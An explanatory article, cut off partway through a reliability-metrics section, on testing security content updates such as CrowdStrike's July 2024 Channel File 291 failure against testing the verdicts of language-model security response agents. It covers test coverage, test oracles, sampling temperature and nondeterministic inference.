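# Testing security content updates and testing language-model response decisions

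## The two kinds of change and the argument about their errors

Endpoint security software runs on an organisation's laptops, desktops and servers (its endpoints) and blocks or reports activity that looks like an attack. Its alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors the organisation's systems. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the team's work into three phases: detection, in which tools raise alerts; analysis, in which people sort real attacks from false alarms; and response, in which they contain the attacker and repair the damage.

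The behaviour of security software can change in two ways without anyone installing a new version. A vendor can send out a content update, which is a signature, rule or configuration file that changes what the software detects or blocks. Or an organisation can hand some of its decisions to a response agent, a language model connected to security tools that investigates an alert and chooses an action, with or without human approval. Both produce errors, but the agent's errors vary from place to place, and people disagree about whether this makes them smaller or only harder to reproduce and trace.

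### How a content update reaches a machine

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an unusually well documented example because the company published a long account of how it works after a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. The Falcon program on each machine is called the "sensor". On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets the sensor see when a process starts or a program writes a file, stop malicious activity immediately, and load early enough in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

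Attackers change their techniques faster than a vendor can safely rebuild a program of that kind, so CrowdStrike keeps many of its detection rules separate from the program. The sensor contains an interpreter, compiled code that reads rule files and compares their patterns with activity on the machine. The rules start from templates, which CrowdStrike likens to pre-made forms in its glossary. To cover a new attack technique, an engineer fills in each field of a form with a pattern or a wildcard that matches anything. The Content Validator, a program in CrowdStrike's cloud, checks the completed form against the template's definition. CrowdStrike then bundles the forms into a "channel file" and sends it to the sensors, which store it on disk for the interpreter to read. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that channel files hold configuration data and are "not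 code or a kernel driver". The sensor's machine-learning models ship with the program, not in these files.

An interpreter reading a fixed file is meant to be deterministic, meaning that the same input and system state always produce the same output. Two computers with the same sensor version, channel file, settings and activity should therefore get the same result. The same file can have different effects at different customers, because each customer's policy determines whether the sensor responds to a match by observing, raising an alert or blocking. But a tester can list and copy these settings.

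### One agent, one alert

A response agent starts work once there is an alert. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a simple version for *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026). It is less autonomous than a commercial product, and its steps are easy to follow.

The researchers imagined an alert about a web server whose only detail was the words "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query first summarises half an hour of network logs, listing the number of events, the most common warnings and the busiest addresses. The language model receives this summary with the alert and writes a plan for collecting more evidence. It may pick up to four prepared database queries and write one of its own, and it must choose keywords for searching the server's text logs. Ordinary code checks the plan and runs it. A second call to the model condenses the results into a summary with a confidence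 score. A third call receives only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one more round.

In the run the researchers print, the search found 286 failed logins for one user from one address. The verdict was malicious, with a confidence of 0.9 and advice to reset the account's password.

A model's context is everything it reads before it decides, including instructions, the alert, retrieved logs and tool results. In this design the model partly builds its own context, because the queries it chooses in the first call determine what evidence it can weigh in the third. The model also writes by sampling, choosing each next word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Two runs on the same alert can therefore query the logs differently and reach different verdicts. Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on logs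 from a real attack sequence in a research dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini returned "malicious" every time. Google's Gemma 3 returned "malicious" 81 times, "uncertain" 15 times and "benign" 4 times. The result shows that one model can give different verdicts on the same starting data, but the rates are a poor guide to current products because the study used one attack scenario and small, cheap models.

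That system stops at a verdict. What follows a verdict in a working product depends on the vendor and on the customer's settings:

- Microsoft documents a Security Alert Triage Agent that marks an alert as a false positive and closes it when it finds no threat, without step-by-step human input. When it finds a threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.
- CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, a product page from 2026, states that the agent takes no automated response actions by default. The customer's security team chooses which actions run on their own and which wait for approval.
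- In the system that Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested, the model only proposes. It draws on a list of five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing address, and restore a computer to service.

Response decisions include isolating a computer, disabling an account, and escalating or closing an alert. Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the network to contain a suspected attack. The two errors that matter most are wrong isolations and wrong dismissals. A wrong isolation cuts off a computer that was not under attack, and if that computer runs a shop's tills or a hospital's bookings, that work stops too. A wrong dismissal closes an alert that a real attack caused, and the attacker carries on. If Eilertsen and colleagues had set up their system to close alerts, Gemma's four "benign" verdicts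 would have been wrong dismissals.

Automatic isolation is older than these agents. Since 2023, Microsoft has sold a function that isolates computers and disables accounts under preset policies. More recently, it has described a security operations centre in which built-in defences isolate a device within seconds while an agent begins to investigate. A research system, *BlueSTAR* (2026), combines fixed rules and a language model in a similar way. Each of its fixed detectors acts on one unambiguous event. For example, a network alert that an internal machine is contacting an attacker's control server triggers isolation at once. The language model then receives a list of the detectors' actions and works out what to add. So an organisation with a response agent usually has fixed rules as well, and has to choose which decisions to leave to the rules and which to the agent.

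### The argument for "varied, therefore smaller"

The July 2024 failure is the natural point of comparison for anyone defending response agents. One bad file did the same damage everywhere within hours, and an agent that judges each case on its own seems unlikely to do that. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. A vendor can fully test a content update before release.
2. Nobody can fully test an agent's decisions before release.
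3. The agent's errors differ from site to site, so each one does little harm.
4. People on the spot notice small errors and correct them.

The conclusion is that losing the ability to test does little harm, because the errors that get through are small and short-lived. This argument is a reconstruction, and someone could accept any one premise without the others. Each premise has some merit.

The claim that content updates are fully testable assumes determinism. If a fault appears on one machine in a given state, it appears on every machine in that state, so a few machines in a laboratory can stand in for millions. A passed test is weaker evidence about an agent, because the next alert brings a context that no tester wrote, and the same context may produce a different decision on a second run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly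 with five other government cyber agencies, warns that the unpredictable behaviour of complex models makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment. This is good support for the premise about agents but not for the premise about content updates, since the difficulty of testing agents does not make content updates fully testable.

Results can also vary between sites because analysts who use Microsoft's triage agent can correct its verdicts on email alerts and save the corrections as lessons in its memory. One company might teach the agent that genuine file-sharing messages come only from a particular provider. Another company's agent, without that lesson, may classify the same message differently. Errors from a bad lesson stay inside the company that taught it. The feature also gives some support to the fourth premise, because the agent records an explanation for each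 verdict and an analyst can overturn the verdict.

But an analyst has to look first. A wrong isolation tends to be noticed, since somebody was probably using the computer. A wrong dismissal sits among other closed alerts, and there may be no sign of trouble until the attacker does something visible. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for wrong isolations but much less so for wrong dismissals.

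### The rival view

Critics of the argument hold that varied errors are no fewer in total and are harder to find. The expected number of errors is the number of decisions multiplied by the average error rate, whether the errors come all at once or gradually. But scattering the errors changes who sees them. When a thousand computers crash in the same hour, the crashes clearly share a cause and one vendor can withdraw the faulty file, whereas wrong decisions spread across a thousand organisations over several months look like unrelated local mistakes.

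Bassill, a security practitioner writing after the July 2024 failure, argues that a bad content update breaks detection, whereas a bad model update changes interpretation, and customers have no clean baseline against which to spot the change. He adds that vendors update the underlying model centrally, so a change for the worse reaches every customer. Bassill builds a competing product that runs on the customer's own hardware, so he has a commercial interest in criticizing centrally run agents, but his point about central updates does not depend on whose product is better. Part of his case may be out of date, because CrowdStrike now advertises version history and rollback for its agents, although rolling back an agent's configuration does not necessarily restore the previous month's model.

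It also bears on the third premise, because errors that look different can have a common cause, such as a shared model or prompt that produces errors at several sites. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies this for institutions that rely on the same trained model, such as banks approving loans or employers screening applicants. Trying a second bank helps an applicant much less than it would if the banks erred independently. The paper also describes cases in which most random seeds, the starting numbers that drive a program's random choices, fail on the same input because the training sample represented it badly, so changing the seed does not help. Buying from different vendors may not help enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth. Neither paper tests response agents, so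 they show only that the third premise needs its own evidence.

As a baseline in their experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues gave the models only the alert and the overview, with no further search of the logs. Gemma called the attack benign in all 100 runs, and it also called the harmless traffic benign in all 100 runs. This was a fixed bias, so repeating the run would never have exposed it.

Another objection to the phrase "little harm" is that even a single error at a single site may have serious consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may chain tools and actions in sequences nobody anticipated, and turn minor errors into major operational or security problems.

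### A running example

Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same response agent, which makes 20 isolation decisions a month at each of them, and 1% of these decisions are wrong isolations. The agent would then make 20,000 decisions a month, with an expected 200 wrong isolations.

The 1% is a guess, but it is roughly in line with two reported figures. CrowdStrike claims that its triage agent agrees with the decisions of the company's own analysts over 98% of the time. In the full version of Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow, 2 of 400 runs on attack-free logs ended in a verdict of malicious. Both figures measure verdicts on alerts, not isolations.

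An average error rate of 1% can arise in different ways. In the EVEN case, every alert type has a 1% chance of error. In the CONCENTRATED case, 2% of alert types have a 50% chance of error and the rest have none. If all types are equally common, this average is also 1%, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

| | EVEN case | CONCENTRATED case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong isolation | 1% for every alert type | 50% for 2% of types, 0% for the others |
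| Expected wrong isolations a month, all organisations | 200 | 200 |
| Expected wrong isolations if all 1,000 organisations face one alert of the same type | 10 | 500 for an error-prone type, 0 for any other |

As long as alerts of all types arrive independently, nobody could tell the two cases apart by counting errors. In both, each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an organisation has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting through a month without a wrong isolation. An average organisation sees one wrong isolation every five months, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Somebody who pooled the records of all 1,000 organisations could see one, because in the CONCENTRATED case all 200 errors in a typical month fall on the same 2% of alert types.

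The EVEN and CONCENTRATED cases produce different results when alerts don't arrive independently. Suppose a popular program ships a new version that sets off the same harmless alert at every organisation on the same day, and each agent has to decide once whether to isolate a computer. In the EVEN case, about 10 organisations have a computer isolated unnecessarily. In the CONCENTRATED case, if the alert belongs to an error-prone type, about 500 do, which is as many errors in one day as there would usually be in two and a half months.

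## Whether a deterministic update can be fully tested

The term "fully testable" combines three conditions, and determinism meets only one of them. Yet the premise that a vendor can fully test a content update before release is based on determinism.

Full testing requires the update's results to be repeatable, which determinism provides. It also requires coverage, meaning that the tester can try every input and machine state that matters before release. Finally, the tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for a given input.

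A signature that marks a file as malicious if it contains a certain run of bytes always gives the same verdict on the same file. Test coverage is still incomplete, because a tester who has no copy of a company's payroll program can't discover that it contains those bytes too. If the tester does have a copy and the scanner flags it, someone must still determine whether the program is harmless, and without the company's help there may be no oracle for checking the verdict.

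Some failures hardly need an oracle. An update that crashes the operating system, for example, is clearly faulty. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was such a crash, so it is a good case for looking at coverage on its own.

### The missing value in Channel File 291

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its Windows sensor with a new template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The template's definition had 21 fields, and both the engineers' rule-writing tool and the Content Validator worked from that definition. But CrowdStrike later found that the sensor code that gathers the details of a pipe event passed only 20 values to the interpreter.

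The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because the interpreter did not need to look up the value. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two new rules in Channel File 291, one with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a pipe event, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

The list consists of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. CrowdStrike published part of a crash dump, a record of a computer's memory at the moment of failure. In the dump, the position after the 20th address held a number that did not point to valid memory. The code checked only that the number wasn't zero, then tried to read memory at that address. When kernel code tries to read invalid memory in this way, Windows stops the whole computer.

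That check for zero complicates the claim of determinism. The code would have skipped the read if the number had been zero, and the read would have succeeded if the number had happened to be a valid address. CrowdStrike notes that the dumps vary with the state of the machine. So the interpreter was deterministic only if "state" includes the stray contents of memory next to the list, which no ordinary test plan would specify. The fault was consistent enough to crash millions of machines, but one passed test would not have proved that it was absent.

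CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows machines running sensor version 7.11 or later were at risk if they were online to receive the file in that period. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. The others needed manual repair one by one, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024).

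The mismatch had got past five earlier checks:

| Check | What it exercised | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Compiling the template into the program | Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code |
| Twelve automated tests | The template on all supported Windows versions | The 21st field had a wildcard in every rule |
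| Stress test, March 5 | A test rule that matched any value, on a variety of operating systems and workloads | The rule did not need the 21st value |
| Four live rules, March 5 to April 24 | Customers' own machines | None of the rules used the 21st field |
| Content Validator, July 19 | The new rules against the template's definition | The definition had 21 fields, so a rule that used the 21st looked valid |

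Microsoft's certification of Windows drivers did not reveal the problem either. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor for certification, but the tests use the channel files current at the time, and CrowdStrike released the July rules months after version 7.11.

CrowdStrike said it released the July rules based on the March stress test, its trust in the Content Validator and the success of earlier rules. None of this evidence came from running the July rules in a sensor. By contrast, CrowdStrike puts new versions of the sensor program through automated and manual testing, uses them internally, and then releases them to early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. TechTarget concluded that rule updates apparently did not get the same testing before release.

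Lighter testing for rule files makes sense if the interpreter can handle any file without crashing. CrowdStrike had designed its interpreter to handle problematic content this way. But the interpreter did not check the length of the input list, so with this template every machine was safe only as long as no rule used one particular field.

### How many tests would have been enough

If each of the 21 fields can be either wildcard or specific, there are 2^21 = 2,097,152 possible combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take just over 24 days. A vendor that wants to respond to a new attack technique within hours can't wait that long, which seems like a good reason to think that nobody could have been expected to find the fault.

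But the fault depended on only one field. A tester could have written 21 rules, each with a specific pattern in a different field and wildcards in the other 20. The rule for the 21st field would have made the interpreter try to read the missing value.

The tests would have caught the mistake only in the real sensor, with a real pipe event to trigger the comparison. All 21 rules would have passed in the Content Validator, because the definition had 21 fields. They would also have passed in a test program that fed the interpreter 21 made-up values, because such a program replaces the sensor code that contained the mistake.

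The fault was not rare, since half of the 2,097,152 combinations have a specific pattern in the 21st field. If CrowdStrike had picked its twelve test rules at random from all the combinations, the chance that every one had a wildcard there would have been (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096. Twelve random rules might still have missed the fault if the interpreter stops at the first field that doesn't match, because it would then seldom reach the 21st. Instead, an engineer chose the data by hand and used a wildcard in that field every time, so another hundred tests written the same way would also have missed the fault.

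A tester can also test fields in pairs and threes without testing every combination. There are 210 ways to choose two fields out of 21 and 1,330 ways to choose three. Together with the 21 single-field tests, this makes 1,561 tests, which take 26 minutes at one a second. They would miss only faults that need four or more specific fields at once, which a tester may reasonably judge unlikely.

"Specific" covers many conditions, although the reasoning so far treats it as one. An engineer can write any number of different patterns, and the text on a live machine can be almost anything. A fault that appears only with one unusual pipe name could survive all 2,097,152 tests. CrowdStrike has since fuzz tested this template, feeding the software large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any break it. Fuzzing makes such a fault less likely to survive, but it can't try every text either.

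The 21 tests do not require hindsight, even though most faults look easy to catch once an engineer has explained them. A tester can decide that every field should be used at least once without suspecting anything about the 21st. CrowdStrike has now adopted this rule. Its automated tests try a specific pattern in each field of every existing template, and every future template must have such tests too. The failure is therefore poor evidence that content updates are untestable, but it does show that a deterministic product can pass many checks that all leave out the same case.

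### Files the vendor has never seen

A crash is always an error, but a detection is an error only if the file is harmless, and the vendor may not know whether it is. Vendors can keep a collection of files known to be harmless and check that a new signature flags none of them. The collection can include Windows and popular commercial programs, but it can't include a booking system written by a hospital's staff or a program that somebody will compile next week.

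One developer described such a case on Microsoft's community forum, in *Official route to request Defender detection review*. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, had quarantined two newly compiled programs as a trojan. Other builds of the same application had passed, including one scanned with the same version of Defender's detection content. The developer compared the builds and found no malicious change, but acknowledged that this did not prove the detection wrong. If this unverified account is accurate, Microsoft could not have tested its content on those files in advance, and even the program's developer could not reliably tell whether the detection was correct.

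In three documented cases of well-known false positives, the vendor could have had the harmless item that was wrongly flagged, or a very similar one, on a test machine.

The oldest of the three is from April 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee released signature file 5958 to detect a virus named W32/Wecorl.a. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, warned that the file misidentified svchost.exe, a valid part of Windows, on Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Windows runs many background services through svchost.exe. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that McAfee's customers lost their network connections or had computers that restarted endlessly. The virus attacked system files, so McAfee needed a signature that could tell infected system files from clean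 ones, but the signature it released failed to do this.

McAfee told corporate customers that its tests had not included XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business product. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) quotes the company's description of the problem as "inadequate coverage of Product and Operating System combinations". The company also blamed a recent change to its test environment. In 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a customer who had questioned a McAfee engineer said that an engineer had altered the environment to match that of one government customer, and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand but consistent with what the company said in public.

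A tester could have caught the fault by installing version 8.7 on a clean copy of XP Service Pack 3, loading the new file, running a scan and checking whether the computer still worked. The correct scan result was known in advance, since svchost.exe is part of Windows. It was also feasible to cover the relevant configurations. These differed in the version of Windows, the version of the product and whether the customer had turned off the scanning of running processes, which prevented the failure. A vendor knows all of these possibilities and could test every combination. If there were ten versions of Windows and three versions of the product, with the setting either on or off, that would take 60 test installations.

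Microsoft Defender has a rule that stops Office macros, small programs inside documents, from calling certain Windows functions directly. According to *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), several content builds released around January 13, 2023, gave this rule faulty detection logic. The rule then deleted files that matched, mostly the shortcuts that people click to open programs. Only customers who had the rule in block mode lost files. Defender also has an audit mode, which records what a rule would have blocked.

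Microsoft could have tested the rule without a list of all the harmless shortcuts, which it could not have kept because every computer has its own set. A tester could have taken a computer with an ordinary Start menu, put the rule in block mode, loaded the new build, and compared the files on the disk before and after. If nobody opens an Office document during the test, the rule has nothing to block, so any deletion is an error. This kind of oracle requires knowing only what the rule is for, and it would probably have been enough here because the faulty logic affected shortcuts to common programs.

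The corrected build did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft published a repair script that recreated them for many of the affected programs, and by January 23 the script was on its fifth version.

In the most recent case, a Defender signature update on April 30, 2026, flagged two root certificates from DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software makers (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. Defender automatically quarantined the two certificates' entries in the part of the Windows registry that stores trusted roots, according to a government response team's notice, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026). According to DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly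 flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic, and nobody had compromised the certificates.

A before-and-after comparison would have worked here too. A tester could have run the update on a Windows machine with the usual DigiCert roots installed and checked whether any trusted certificate disappeared. Testing against a collection of harmless files might have missed the problem, because the certificates were registry entries. Recovery was easier than in 2023 because the corrected content restored the certificates automatically, according to Notebookcheck.

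In all three cases the main gap was in coverage, but the sample is biased. A false positive on a Windows file or a common certificate affects thousands of organisations at once, so it makes the news and the vendor has to explain the error publicly. When a signature removes a program that only one company uses, that company complains to the vendor and there is seldom a public account. The weak oracle probably causes more errors than the published cases suggest, though each affects fewer people.

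McAfee's response in 2010 also dealt with this problem. The engineer told customers about a planned laboratory where McAfee would test new signature files against their standard images. A standard image is a copy of the software a customer installs on each computer. The customer would in effect supply the oracle, because anything on the image counts as harmless until somebody shows otherwise. This would protect home-made programs, but only for customers who sent in an image and kept it up to date.

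Customers can do something similar themselves. 404 Tech Support's organisation chose to send each new signature file to a cross-section of its computers before the rest. This tests the update on files and settings that the vendor lacks, but it takes extra work and delays protection for most of the machines.

### What repeatability is worth

On August 18, 2026, Defender's scans began to crash on many Windows computers. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports that administrators first suspected an infection, then found they could reproduce the crash on other computers just by starting a quick scan. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender va in crash durante le scansioni* (2026) lists five content versions that users had linked to the crash, and some users reproduced it with several versions in a row. As in CrowdStrike's case, the software tried to use an invalid memory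 address, but this crashed only the antivirus process, not all of Windows. Microsoft fixed the problem in a later content version.

Pre-release testing had again missed a crash, apparently in a routine operation. But because the crash was repeatable, it was much easier to deal with once it had occurred. If a scan also fails on a computer with no sign of infection, an attack is a less likely explanation. Anyone with an affected machine can load the corrected content and run the same scan to see whether the repair works. The vendor can then run that scan as a test on every later release.

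To repeat a failure, a tester needs to know what was on the machine, which can be hard to determine. In the certificate case, Notebookcheck reports that some users still saw the alert on a content version later than the one with the fix, and suggests that the correction had not reached every delivery route. The version number alone may therefore not be enough to establish what was on a machine.

CrowdStrike's repairs in 2024 show how much a vendor can fix once it understands a single failure. On the day of the crash, it wrote a check for the tool that builds the sensor. The check compares the number of values the code supplies with the number in the template's definition, and CrowdStrike used it to confirm that no other template on any platform had a mismatch. It corrected the sensor code to supply 21 values and added a length check to the interpreter. It also began testing every new rule,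 instead of relying on tests of the first rule from each template, and releasing rules in stages.

The build check compares two numbers. If they match, this fault can't occur in any of the 2,097,152 combinations or with any text that a live machine might supply, which no list of test cases could establish. The length check similarly prevents the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, whichever field a rule specifies. These checks are the best reason to believe that content updates are fully testable, because with ordinary code an engineer can sometimes rule out a whole class of failure by examining the program instead of trying the inputs one at a time. But this method works only for failures that somebody can define exactly. Reading past the end of the list is already defined that way, but removing a harmless file isn't unless somebody can say which files are harmless.

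A permanent test also has to stay in place. If the engineer's account is right, McAfee's tests stopped protecting it because somebody had rearranged the environment they ran in. The test must also be broad, because the next fault is rarely identical to the last one. A test for anything missing from a clean machine might have caught the loss of DigiCert's certificates in 2026, which a test for missing shortcuts would have missed.

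Testing can be incomplete and still work well. 404 Tech Support estimated in 2010 that McAfee had released signature files almost daily for about four years with only one failure like this. That would be roughly one failure in a thousand or more releases, but the estimate is one customer's impression, and IEEE Spectrum's writer recalled another false-positive problem at McAfee in 2008. The published accounts do not give a general failure rate for content updates, because vendors explain the updates that go badly wrong and have no reason to describe the others.

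A vendor cannot fully test a content update, but it can test the fields, product versions and settings that it can list. It can sometimes prove that a defined kind of failure is impossible, and it can usually reproduce a failure that it missed and prevent it from recurring. Defenders of response agents are right that the older method was never completely safe. To show that little is lost by giving it up, they would need to show that an agent's mistakes can also be reproduced and turned into tests that remain useful.

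## Why the same agent can decide differently

An engineer has to reproduce an agent's mistake before turning it into a lasting test. But a response agent's decision can change for several unrelated reasons. The model generates its words partly at random. The servers that run it do slightly different arithmetic from one minute to the next. The context differs between alerts and between sites. Somebody may also have changed the model or its instructions since the last run.

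Engineers can often switch off the randomness, and they can often stabilise the arithmetic if they accept slower responses. They can't remove the influence of context, because an agent that gave the same answer whatever the logs contained would be useless.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

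p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a response agent is about to name an action and only two tokens are plausible, "isolate" with a score of 2 and "monitor" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "isolate" has a probability of 73%, so roughly one run in four ends in "monitor". The probability of "isolate" rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.995% at 0.1. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

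A seed determines the sequence of random numbers used in sampling, so an engineer who fixes the seed gets the same draws again without lowering the temperature.

Customers can't always use these settings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, cites Microsoft documentation that lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's service rejects requests that include the setting, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting but ignores it. When DeepSeek's R1 model was sent the same prompt twice at temperature zero, it gave the same correct answer both times, but the derivations differed token by token. This difference hardly matters in an exam that marks only the answer, but a response agent may choose its log queries based on such intermediate steps.

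### How other customers' requests change an answer

Hosted models still give different answers to identical requests at temperature zero, even though token selection is no longer random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model's scores come from a very large number of additions, so the order can change their last digits.

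For a given set of requests, a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, adds up its results in a fixed order. When the company multiplied the same two grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. Many engineers believe instead that the order varies because a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

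A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the set of requests in the batch varies. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute a whole sum alone. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. In the three-digit example, this is like adding the two 4s together before adding them to 1000. A customer's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the customer can't see or control. No information passes from one customer to another.

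Usually a change in the last digits makes no difference, because one token scores well above the others. But suppose "isolate" scores 2.000 and "monitor" scores 1.999. At temperature 0, the agent isolates the computer. If adding the numbers in a different order raises the score of "monitor" by 0.002, the agent leaves the computer connected. At temperature 1, the same change would only lower the probability of "isolate" from 50.025% to 49.975%.

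Once one token differs, the rest of the output can differ too, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences early on can change the chain of thought and affect accuracy. In a workflow like the one Eilertsen and colleagues built, a single different token could change which logs the model searches.

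Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

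Both continuations are true, so the experiment shows how often the text changes, not how often a decision would. A verdict is also much shorter than 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that numerical differences matter less when answers are short and when the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, although they can change the text at temperatures above zero too. A test by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, is a better guide to decisions. It used 1,319 school maths problems, and changing only the server load changed the model's answer to 33 of them, or 2.5%. Security alerts may be more or less sensitive than maths problems, but the result suggests that numerical differences change a few decisions and leave most the same.

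### What deterministic serving costs

The company replaced the routines that do the additions with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds (about 60% longer than the standard software) after the company improved one routine.

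By 2026 vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, both had such a mode. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings on two larger models. Their own system, Detent, keeps many of the faster routines and fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the work the server sends to the GPU, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. Both systems were tested by their own developers, but the results suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason to give up determinism.

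The slowdown may still explain why few customers have deterministic serving. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed a deterministic answer could force a whole batch through slower routines and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic serving was then largely confined to debugging and verification. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". An organisation that wants repeatable decisions would probably have to run the model itself or find a vendor that runs it in a deterministic mode.

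It would also have to check that the mode works with its chosen model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied four things that should not affect the output: the other requests in the batch, how the server splits a long prompt, whether the model reads a passage as part of the prompt or writes it itself, and whether the server reuses stored work from an earlier request. They compared the models' scores bit for bit.

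With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, vLLM's standard mode gave identical scores in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, and its deterministic mode did so in all 296. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang that Qin and colleagues tried produced mismatches in all four tests. When the server split the same prompt differently, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. The researchers point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and a slightly different score often leads to the same token. But an engineer who turns on deterministic mode may still get different decisions from the same prompt.

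The researchers' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used proof-checking software to verify that other requests and stored work can't affect the scores. CrowdStrike's new build check similarly rules out a mismatch in the number of fields without trying every rule. Vosti is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

All these guarantees assume that the model, software and hardware stay the same. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists unannounced model updates and replaced routines among the reasons commercial services give varying results. To limit the problem, the paper compared methods only on the same day and used a fixed version of the model where the provider offered one. Changing the agent's instructions has a similar effect, but the person who makes the change knows about it.

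### Five runs of the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements of how much agents vary. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

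Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any differences would come from the servers rather than from sampling. The reasoning models had no such setting and ran at their defaults, so differences between their runs may also come from sampling.

Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement between runs by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of this value over all tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task in 4 runs out of 5, p is 0.8 and the value for that task is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

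| Successes in 5 runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

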